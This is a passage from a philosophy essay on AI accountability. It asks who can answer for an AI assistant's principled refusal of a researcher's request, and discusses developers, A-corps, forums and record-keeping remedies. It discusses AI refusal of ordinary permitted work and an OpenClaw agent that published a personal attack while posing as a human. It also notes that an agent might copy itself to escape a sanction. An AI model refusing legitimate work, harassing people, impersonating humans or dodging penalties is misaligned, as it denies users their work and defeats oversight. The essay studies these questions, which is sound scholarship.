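So far the companies have had no particular stake in the request. Now suppose an employee of the AI company asked for the training examples because the company wanted them for its own model, and the instance gave the same two-sentence refusal. This is plausible because Anthropic's constitution allows Claude to refuse Anthropic itself. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) also observe in *How to Count AIs* that the company tries to give Claude goals that hold even when its own employees demand otherwise.

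If a journalist or regulator asks about this refusal, the company will have to answer for a dissent it opposed. It can explain the refusal by publishing the request and the reply, saying how often that version of the model refuses such work, and describing what changes the result. Speaking for the dissent is different, because the company would have to make the best case for it and answer objections to it.

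On Sparrow and Flenady's account, a company answering for an AI's refusal would have to stand behind the claim that the work was wrong, which it cannot honestly do while it wants the work done. It can summarise the AI's reasons fairly, as the majority on a court can summarise a dissent before rejecting it, but readers who want the case for a dissent turn to what the dissenting judge wrote. If the company later changes its mind, it can make the argument in its own name.

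The company must still answer for its own decisions. It chose to build a model that can refuse, and it must decide whether to respect the refusal, get the examples elsewhere or retrain the model. A parliament that exempts conscientious objectors from military service is in a similar position. It has to defend the exemption and how the state treats those who use it, but it doesn't have to share any objector's beliefs.

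The company has a conflict of interest because it wants the refused work done and controls most of the evidence about the refusal. It has the model's parameters, the logs, any hidden reasoning and the tools for looking inside the model. It can gain by calling the refusal a malfunction, which makes the refusal easier to overrule, or a sign of good character, which may impress customers. It can also train the next version not to refuse.

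Coeckelbergh notes that parties to an accident may have an interest in misrepresenting their part in it. One of his examples is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began making racist and misogynistic comments in 2016 after talking to Twitter users. He cites researchers who mainly held its designers and developers responsible and argued that the media coverage served Microsoft's interests. Air Canada is a simpler example. Its representative admitted that the chatbot had misled a customer, but the airline later denied that it could be liable for what the chatbot said.

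An explanation can be true even if the company giving it has a conflict of interest. Anthropic may well be right that its models refused safety research too readily, but part of its evidence came from inside the model, where outsiders could not check it. Users also had to take OpenAI's word that a tool had mistakenly flagged David Mayer's name.

A developer could borrow the English courts' practice of appointing someone to put the case for a defendant who is unfit to stand trial. Before retraining a model that has refused its instructions, the developer could give the complete record to someone outside the company and ask them to find and argue the strongest reasons for the refusal. This advocate could not answer as the model that refused, but would have no motive to make the refusal look foolish.

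If models are moral agents, a developer that misreports a model's dissent wrongs the model, which cannot correct the report once the conversation has ended. If they are not, the misreport does not wrong the model, and "speaking for" the refusal just means arguing for a position the developer rejects. Outside scrutiny would still be useful, because the position might be correct and the developer has a reason to overlook that.

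### A company run by AIs

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, partly because it is hard under existing law to identify which AI did something. They imagine a user who lets an AI assistant improve a slow home internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself and brings in models from other companies. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because one of these AIs connected the house to a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the models involved no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that apparently approved the connection.

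They distinguish "thin identity," which connects each action of an AI to a human who can be held responsible, from "thick identity," which sorts the AIs themselves into lasting units with coherent goals so that the law can penalize the right one. To show why penalties need the right target, they describe identical twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whenever either twin behaves badly. If Betty doesn't care about her sister, punishing Anna will never deter Betty.

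The researcher can establish thin identity with little trouble because the university's contract names the software company. Thick identity is harder to establish because the instance has ended and the version cannot answer for the refusal.

The proposed solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which AIs would run and human beings would own. The law would require the owners to disclose their ownership. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Its AI manager would hold a secret digital key and could give other AIs limited permissions, such as to inspect network settings or spend up to 100 dollars. Each action would carry a digital signature, so investigators could trace who had authorised it. The law would treat each action as the A-corp's own, even after every AI involved had stopped running. The owners would normally lose no more than their stake, although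 courts could hold them liable for more in cases such as fraud.

Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps to develop coherent goals without anyone having to settle what an AI is. AIs need money and computing power to achieve anything, so those in charge of an A-corp's resources should share control only with AIs that have the same goals. Arbel and colleagues predict that A-corps that choose badly will waste their resources and lose out to competitors, but they may overestimate how well AI managers can judge one another's goals.

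Suppose the researcher's assistant had belonged to an A-corp. The A-corp would have the necessary tie to the refusal, because the law would count the refusal as its act. It could also respond to a challenge, because its current manager could consider the taxi receipts and withdraw the refusal. Unlike an ordinary instance, the manager could also change the instructions for all the AIs that work for the A-corp.

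As Arbel and colleagues describe it, an A-corp could pay for a refusal but could not give the refuser's reasons for it. The signatures would show which AI had permission to send the reply, but not why it objected. A manager with only the signatures and the transcript would have to guess the reasons, as would anyone else.

The law could fix part of this by requiring A-corps to record their reasons whenever they refuse work on principle. An A-corp might then answer for a refusal better than an office that the software company created to do so. If the A-corp had held for years to a goal of never helping to conceal wrongdoing, its current manager could defend the refusal as following its own policy. People accept such answers from ordinary companies whose staff have changed. But the written reasons might still leave out what led to the refusal, as they do for other models.

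Making an A-corp pay compensation for every delay would also give its managers an incentive to refuse less often, whether or not the refusals were right. Having to pay wouldn't give the refuser any reason to think that the work was acceptable.

Arbel and colleagues say their proposal does not depend on whether AIs are conscious or matter morally. If models are not moral agents, an A-corp can still compensate the laboratory, but its human owners would have to justify running a business that turns away such work. If models are moral agents, the AI that refused and the AI that manages the A-corp may be different agents who disagree. The manager, like the developer, would then have to answer for a refusal it opposed, and the A-corp's money would give it a reason to call the refusal a mistake.

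## When nobody qualifies, say what is lost

So far the researcher has had a saved copy of the exchange and at least one company with relevant information. Suppose instead that the researcher closed the conversation without saving it, and nobody asks about the delay until the foundation that paid for the project reviews it two years later. By then the software company has deleted its logs. The AI company, which never made a promise like Anthropic's, has retired the model version and deleted its parameters. Its staff reply that they never imagined such a request and that the model should have written the examples. The only remaining evidence is the researcher's memory that the assistant objected on principle to something about silence and wrongdoing.

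None of the three candidates can now answer for the refusal. A later instance can't reopen the conversation or read a transcript of it. Nobody can run the model version, so we can't find out how often it refused such requests. The developer shaped the model but doesn't know the instance's reasons and doesn't want to defend the refusal.

Some people would say this hardly matters, because a refusal is a tool's output and nobody is owed a reason when a tool stops working. Others would accept the company's answer, since the company still exists and has stated its position. Whether either view is right depends on what is lost and who loses it.

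### What the foundation can still do

In *Holding others responsible* (2009), Macnamara complains that philosophers mostly discuss who is responsible, and for what, and neglect the people who hold them responsible. Scholars of public accountability give those people more attention. In *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025), Kun explains that an agent is accountable to a forum if the forum can request information about what the agent did, discuss it with the agent, and sanction the agent. This is broader than Shoemaker's accountability because it includes explaining oneself as well as facing the consequences. Kun's example is Magna Carta, which in 1215 let the English barons elect 25 barons as a forum for the king. Any four of the 25 could take a complaint to him and demand redress, and if he gave none, the 25 could use force.

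In the researcher's case, the foundation is the forum. It can request information, but the companies have none about this refusal. It can discuss the AI company's general policy on refusals, but not how the policy applied here. It can still impose a sanction, such as forbidding the researchers it funds to use the assistant, but it would do so without hearing an explanation of the refusal.

Kun allows a responsible party to answer on an AI's behalf, and he thinks the real purpose of accountability is to improve future conduct, with punishment only a means to that. This is the best argument for accepting the company's answer. If the next model writes such examples, the foundation has what it wanted. But the company has to know which way to change the model. If the refusal was sound, a "correction" would make the next model worse, and the foundation has no evidence to support an objection.

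Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, argue that in some arrangements accountability is impossible however hard people try. Drawing on 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, they describe "constitutive AI unaccountability", in which no available actor can fill the role of answering for what happened. They compare that role to a company directorship. Expertise alone doesn't make someone a director. An institution has to appoint them, and it appoints people it expects to be capable of the job. They say an AI system cannot fill the answering role because it cannot understand or experience consequences.

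Nguyen and colleagues' main example is OpenClaw, open-source software for running AI agents. In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent offered a change to the code of matplotlib, a popular programming library, and a maintainer rejected it. The agent then wrote and published a personal attack on the maintainer. It presented itself online as a human coder, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person who ran it. Nguyen and colleagues checked the case against 20 conditions that undermine accountability and found 17 of them. They admit they may have found so many because they chose such an autonomous system.

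They also place the conditions on a scale, which helps with the researcher's case because some of its failures were easier to prevent than others. Existing measures would have saved the transcript. Saving the parameters might have needed a new rule obliging developers to keep retired versions. Getting an answer from the instance belongs at the far end of the scale, where no arrangement would help, only if models lack the capacities that answering requires, as Nguyen and colleagues assume. If models are moral agents, the instance could have answered, and it is silent only because someone closed the conversation and other people deleted the records. Much of what now looks impossible to fix could therefore have been prevented two years earlier.

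### What the researcher loses

The researcher never learns why the work was supposed to be wrong. If the lost reply mentioned embezzlement, the laboratory has also lost a warning about its own small model. This is a loss even if the AI is only a tool, like a printer that jams, because that would show at most that nobody owed the researcher a reason.

The AI company's reply doesn't give the reason either. Hubbs thinks a disavowal can be a complete answer, but this company is disavowing a refusal it has never read. It knows only what the researcher remembers, and someone annoyed by a refusal may not remember the best part of it.

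The researcher has also lost the chance to argue. While the conversation was open, they could have explained about the taxi receipts, and the instance might have dropped its objection or suggested a better set of examples. The company's staff agree with the researcher, but they never shared the objection, so neither the researcher nor the foundation can learn from their agreement whether the case for the examples would have answered it.

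Perhaps the researcher is looking for a single opponent who never existed. *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) borrows the sociologist Bruno Latour's idea that an action can be a "composition" of many contributors, none of whom could have produced it alone. A refusal depends on the people who wrote the training data, those who ranked the model's outputs and those who drafted its principles. Singhal compares the trained model to a speed bump, which keeps slowing drivers long after the engineer who wanted them to slow down has gone home. In Singhal's view, the model is neither a neutral tool nor an independent agent, and only people and institutions can be held to account, each according to what they knew and could have changed.

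This is a good reply to the tool view because it explains how a refusal can carry human judgements that deserve an argument, but it helps the researcher less. Someone who ranked a cautious reply above a reckless one can defend that ranking, but never considered expense claims. Singhal accepts that training sometimes produces behaviour that no contributor anticipated. The researcher could question every contributor and still not hear a justification for this refusal, because none of them weighed silence against false alarms.

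### What the refuser loses, if it is an agent

If the instance was a moral agent, it has lost the chance to defend itself. The foundation may write in its review that the assistant malfunctioned, and nobody can contradict it. Duff regards answering as a right of the accused, and some philosophers think a person can be harmed after death. In *Blaming the dead*, Jefferson (2024) mentions reputation as one of the interests that may outlast a life. A nameless instance that existed for ten minutes has little reputation to protect, if any, so I wouldn't put much weight on this harm, though a false report about why it refused would still be unfair to it.

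Nobody can persuade the instance that refused, either. That is a loss to the refuser as well as to the researcher, since a conscientious person who has misjudged a request would presumably want to know. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) observes that a model which gave harmful advice in one session does not remember it in the next and has no commitment to correcting it. The same is true of a mistaken refusal, and the instance that made it could not reconsider after the researcher left.

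The instance that refused can't take credit either. If another university later trained a similar model to keep quiet and that model overlooked a real fraud, the instance would have been right. But any praise would probably go to the AI company, whose staff thought the instance was wrong.

Human objectors can also show they are sincere by giving something up. A man who goes to prison instead of joining the army gives even his opponents some reason to believe him. The instance gave up no wages or freedom, and its conversation would soon have ended anyway. Longer-lived AI agents have a related problem. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, point out that people cannot easily change their bodies or relationships to escape a sanction, whereas an agent might copy itself and obtain new credentials. An agent that accepted a penalty would therefore prove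 little unless others could be sure it had not escaped the penalty.

The tool view is strongest here, because if models are not moral agents, there was nobody to defend, persuade or praise, and these losses disappear. If models are moral agents, the company's answer makes the losses worse, because the only surviving account of the refusal comes from people who disagree with it. Singhal describes a general pattern in which the model gets the blame for a failure and the people and institutions behind it escape it. "The model should have written the examples" fits that pattern, since the company says nothing about how it came to train a model that wouldn't.

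### What everyone else loses

Other laboratories that want to reduce false alarms would like to know whether the assistant noticed a danger or merely reacted to a word. The question matters even if the assistant is only a tool, just as someone whose smoke alarm goes off wants to know whether there is a fire or a flat battery, without thinking the alarm is a moral agent. The company can offer an opinion, but it has no more evidence than the researcher, and it is more convenient for the company to call the refusal a malfunction.

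The difference matters more for a model than for one employee who refuses. Singhal notes that a flaw in the training data or the written principles affects every deployment of a model at once. If the refusal was a malfunction, many other users may have met it too, and the next version may have the same flaw because it was trained on the same data. If the refusal was sound, those users may all have received a warning that the next version will no longer give.

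Nobody can apologise for the refusal as its author, either. The OpenClaw agent posted an apology but immediately went on submitting code to other projects, which Nguyen and colleagues treat as a sign that the agent could not learn from consequences. The companies can sincerely apologise for deleting the records and for selling an assistant that held up the project. But the AI company would give up nothing by apologising for the judgement itself, because it never shared that judgement.

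Blame is more complicated. Jefferson discusses Helen, a character in David Lodge's novel *Thinks…*, who discovers after her husband's death that he was repeatedly unfaithful. Helen writes in her diary that she would divorce him if he were alive. Jefferson thinks Helen's blame is fitting, although it can no longer serve its purpose. In *Why We Blame the Dead* (Blog of the APA, 2026), Jefferson explains that Helen wants recognition from the one person who could give it, and he no longer exists.

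People can also blame the dead to send a message to the living. Jefferson argues that the crowd who pulled down the statue of the slave trader Edward Colston in Bristol in June 2020 were taking a stand on racism in front of their contemporaries, and that it didn't matter that Colston would never feel ashamed. Researchers could likewise tell developers what they expect from an assistant by publicly criticising its refusal, and this would work just as well if the assistant were a tool.

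But Helen knows what her husband did and has good reason to call it wrong, whereas the foundation doesn't know whether the refusal was wrong. Jefferson warns against turning the dead into symbols and says a judgement of their guilt should rest on the facts, which are missing here. Blaming the instance would therefore be unfounded as well as futile. It is fair to blame the AI company if it was careless about training or records, but not for a judgement it neither made nor wanted.

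### Silence that people already accept

People tolerate some human refusers they cannot question. During the First World War the British army executed Private Harry Farr, aged 25, for refusing to fight. He was one of more than 300 soldiers executed for military offences whose cases the government later reviewed. In Hansard (1998), the record of debates in Parliament, a minister concedes that, eighty years later, the surviving evidence is not enough to distinguish men who deliberately deserted from men who were not guilty. The files were sparse, and people had since learned more about the psychological effects of war, so nobody could tell whether a man had made a decision or had broken down.

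The government gave up on judging the men individually. According to Hansard (2000), it instead recognised them as victims of the war and asked for their names to go on war memorials. Campaigners still pressed for pardons. People apparently find it easier to accept not knowing why a dead man refused than to accept an official record that condemns him when nobody can show he deserved it.

People also accept a silence more easily when nobody could have prevented it. Death is usually such a case, but here the state had executed the men whose reasons it later wanted to know. The two companies are in a similar position on a much smaller scale, since they deleted the logs and the parameters. An objector who died in prison would at least have left proof that the refusal was sincere, which the instance could not do.

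Jurors are alive and know their reasons, but English law almost never lets anyone ask for them. The judge Lord Devlin called the jury an "oracle deprived of the right of being ambiguous", a remark that Coen and Doak (2017) quote in *Embedding Explained Jury Verdicts in the English Criminal Trial*. They find no single origin for the rule and note exceptions, such as when a judge asks a jury to explain a manslaughter conviction that could rest on several grounds. The rule is partly meant to protect jurors from pressure to explain themselves. Its defenders also argue that jurors may have a feel for a case that they can't put into words. The rule also lets a jury acquit someone the law would convict, which is probably the nearest a juror comes to refusing on principle. Coen and Doak consider such acquittals illegitimate and want juries to give reasons.

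Jurors deliberate in secret and usually don't explain their verdicts, so a defendant cannot argue with their reasoning and the public cannot tell a conscientious acquittal from a muddled one. The philosopher Lewis Ross, in LSE's *Why it's time to allow researchers access to jury deliberations* (2023), objects that secrecy also stops researchers from finding out whether prejudice affects verdicts. People tolerate this partly because everyone in court has heard the evidence and knows what the jury had to decide. The European Court of Human Rights made this a condition in *Taxquet v Belgium*. It held that jurors need not give reasons but found that Taxquet had lacked the safeguards he needed to understand why he was found guilty, the Law Gazette reports. Clear directions from the judge and precise questions to the jury can be enough, according to a judicial opinion on the legal database Lexploria.

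The foundation has nothing comparable, because the request and the reply are both gone. The instance also doesn't need a juror's protection from angry defendants, since it has no home they could follow it to. But one purpose of the rule still applies. A juror who had to satisfy the government before acquitting would acquit less often, and a model that had to satisfy its developer before refusing might also refuse less often, including when refusing was right.

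### Partial substitutes

The most useful substitute is a short statement of reasons, made at the time of the refusal and kept by someone on record. Even one sentence can make a difference. Coen and Doak describe the trial of the Earl of Hardwicke, who had supplied cocaine to an undercover reporter. The jury convicted him but told the judge in a note that it would have acquitted him if the law had allowed it, because the reporter's methods were "extreme provocation". The judge suspended his two-year sentence.

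*Always-On Agents* (2026) recommends that AI agents with lasting and consequential memory record what they knew, when they knew it and why they acted. It excludes systems with only temporary memory, so an ordinary conversation like the researcher's would fall outside it, although a refusal can have consequences long after the conversation ends. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* describes early-stage proposals to give individual conversations with a model their own identifiers. With an identifier and two or three sentences of reasons, the researcher could have shown the foundation which conversation it was and what the objection had been, and at least part of the instance's defence would have been on file. The stated reasons might not be the ones that caused the refusal, and nobody could debate them with the instance afterwards, but other people could test them.

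Stating reasons also helps anyone who means to try again. A user can delete the refusal, return to an earlier point in the conversation and send a different request. The user remembers the failed attempt, but the assistant has no record of it. Suppose the instance had written, "I won't do this because your model will also screen payments to suppliers." An honest researcher would reply that it won't, or would change the design, but a dishonest one would restart the conversation and make the request without mentioning the suppliers.

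How much this matters depends on what the user could do with the work. For examples about expense claims, the risk is small, and an honest researcher gains more from a full explanation than a dishonest one does. For a request about a dangerous pathogen, a precise explanation could show the user how to get round the refusal, so a bare "no" may be better. For requests between these extremes, the assistant could give the user the general reason and put the details in a record that only an independent reviewer may open. Curci (2019), in *Twelve Angrier Men*, recommends a somewhat similar practice used by Spanish juries, which deliberate in secret and then issue written findings. The user would have to trust the reviewer, and someone would have to store the conversation securely.

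When no reasons survive, the foundation can still make a finding of fact without a verdict, much as an English jury does when a defendant is unfit to stand trial. It might record that the assistant probably refused, that the project lost three weeks, and that nobody can now establish whether the refusal was justified. This would clear the researcher of inventing an excuse and keep "malfunction" from being recorded as fact. In 2006 the British government did something similar for the executed soldiers. The Death Penalty Information Center's *International Second Thoughts* quotes the defence secretary, Des Browne, as saying that injustices had clearly occurred, "even if we cannot say which". *WWI soldiers to be pardoned* (2006) reports that the group pardon did not quash the convictions or sentences. Such a finding is honest and takes little effort, but it treats everyone alike, so anyone who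 was right to refuse is never vindicated.

Reconsidering the request on its merits does more for the work. The foundation could ask a small panel whether anyone should write the examples, and the researcher could explain the taxi receipts to people able to change their minds. The researcher would then get to have the argument they missed, though with a different opponent, and this works equally well if the assistant was only a tool. The panel may not think of the objection the instance had in mind, so it should look for the strongest case against the request before deciding. It should also record its decision so that a persistent user can't keep asking new panels until one agrees.

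No-fault compensation would cover the three weeks. Where no candidate is capable of being accountable, Nguyen and colleagues think the law can only contain the problem, for instance by making people liable regardless of fault or by restricting where such systems may operate. Leibo and colleagues suggest funding the payments through a "digital peculium", which would require an AI agent to have registered capital or insurance against the damage it might cause. In Roman law, a *peculium* was a separate fund that a slave owner could give a slave for doing business, and the owner's liability was limited to that fund.

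Like an A-corp, a company that had to pay for every refusal would have a reason to make its models refuse less. The software company could instead promise to pay only when a refusal delays legitimate work and the company cannot produce a record of the reasons. It would then save money by keeping records, and would have less reason to discourage refusals. The university would get some money for the delay, but the company still couldn't say whether the assistant had been right to refuse.
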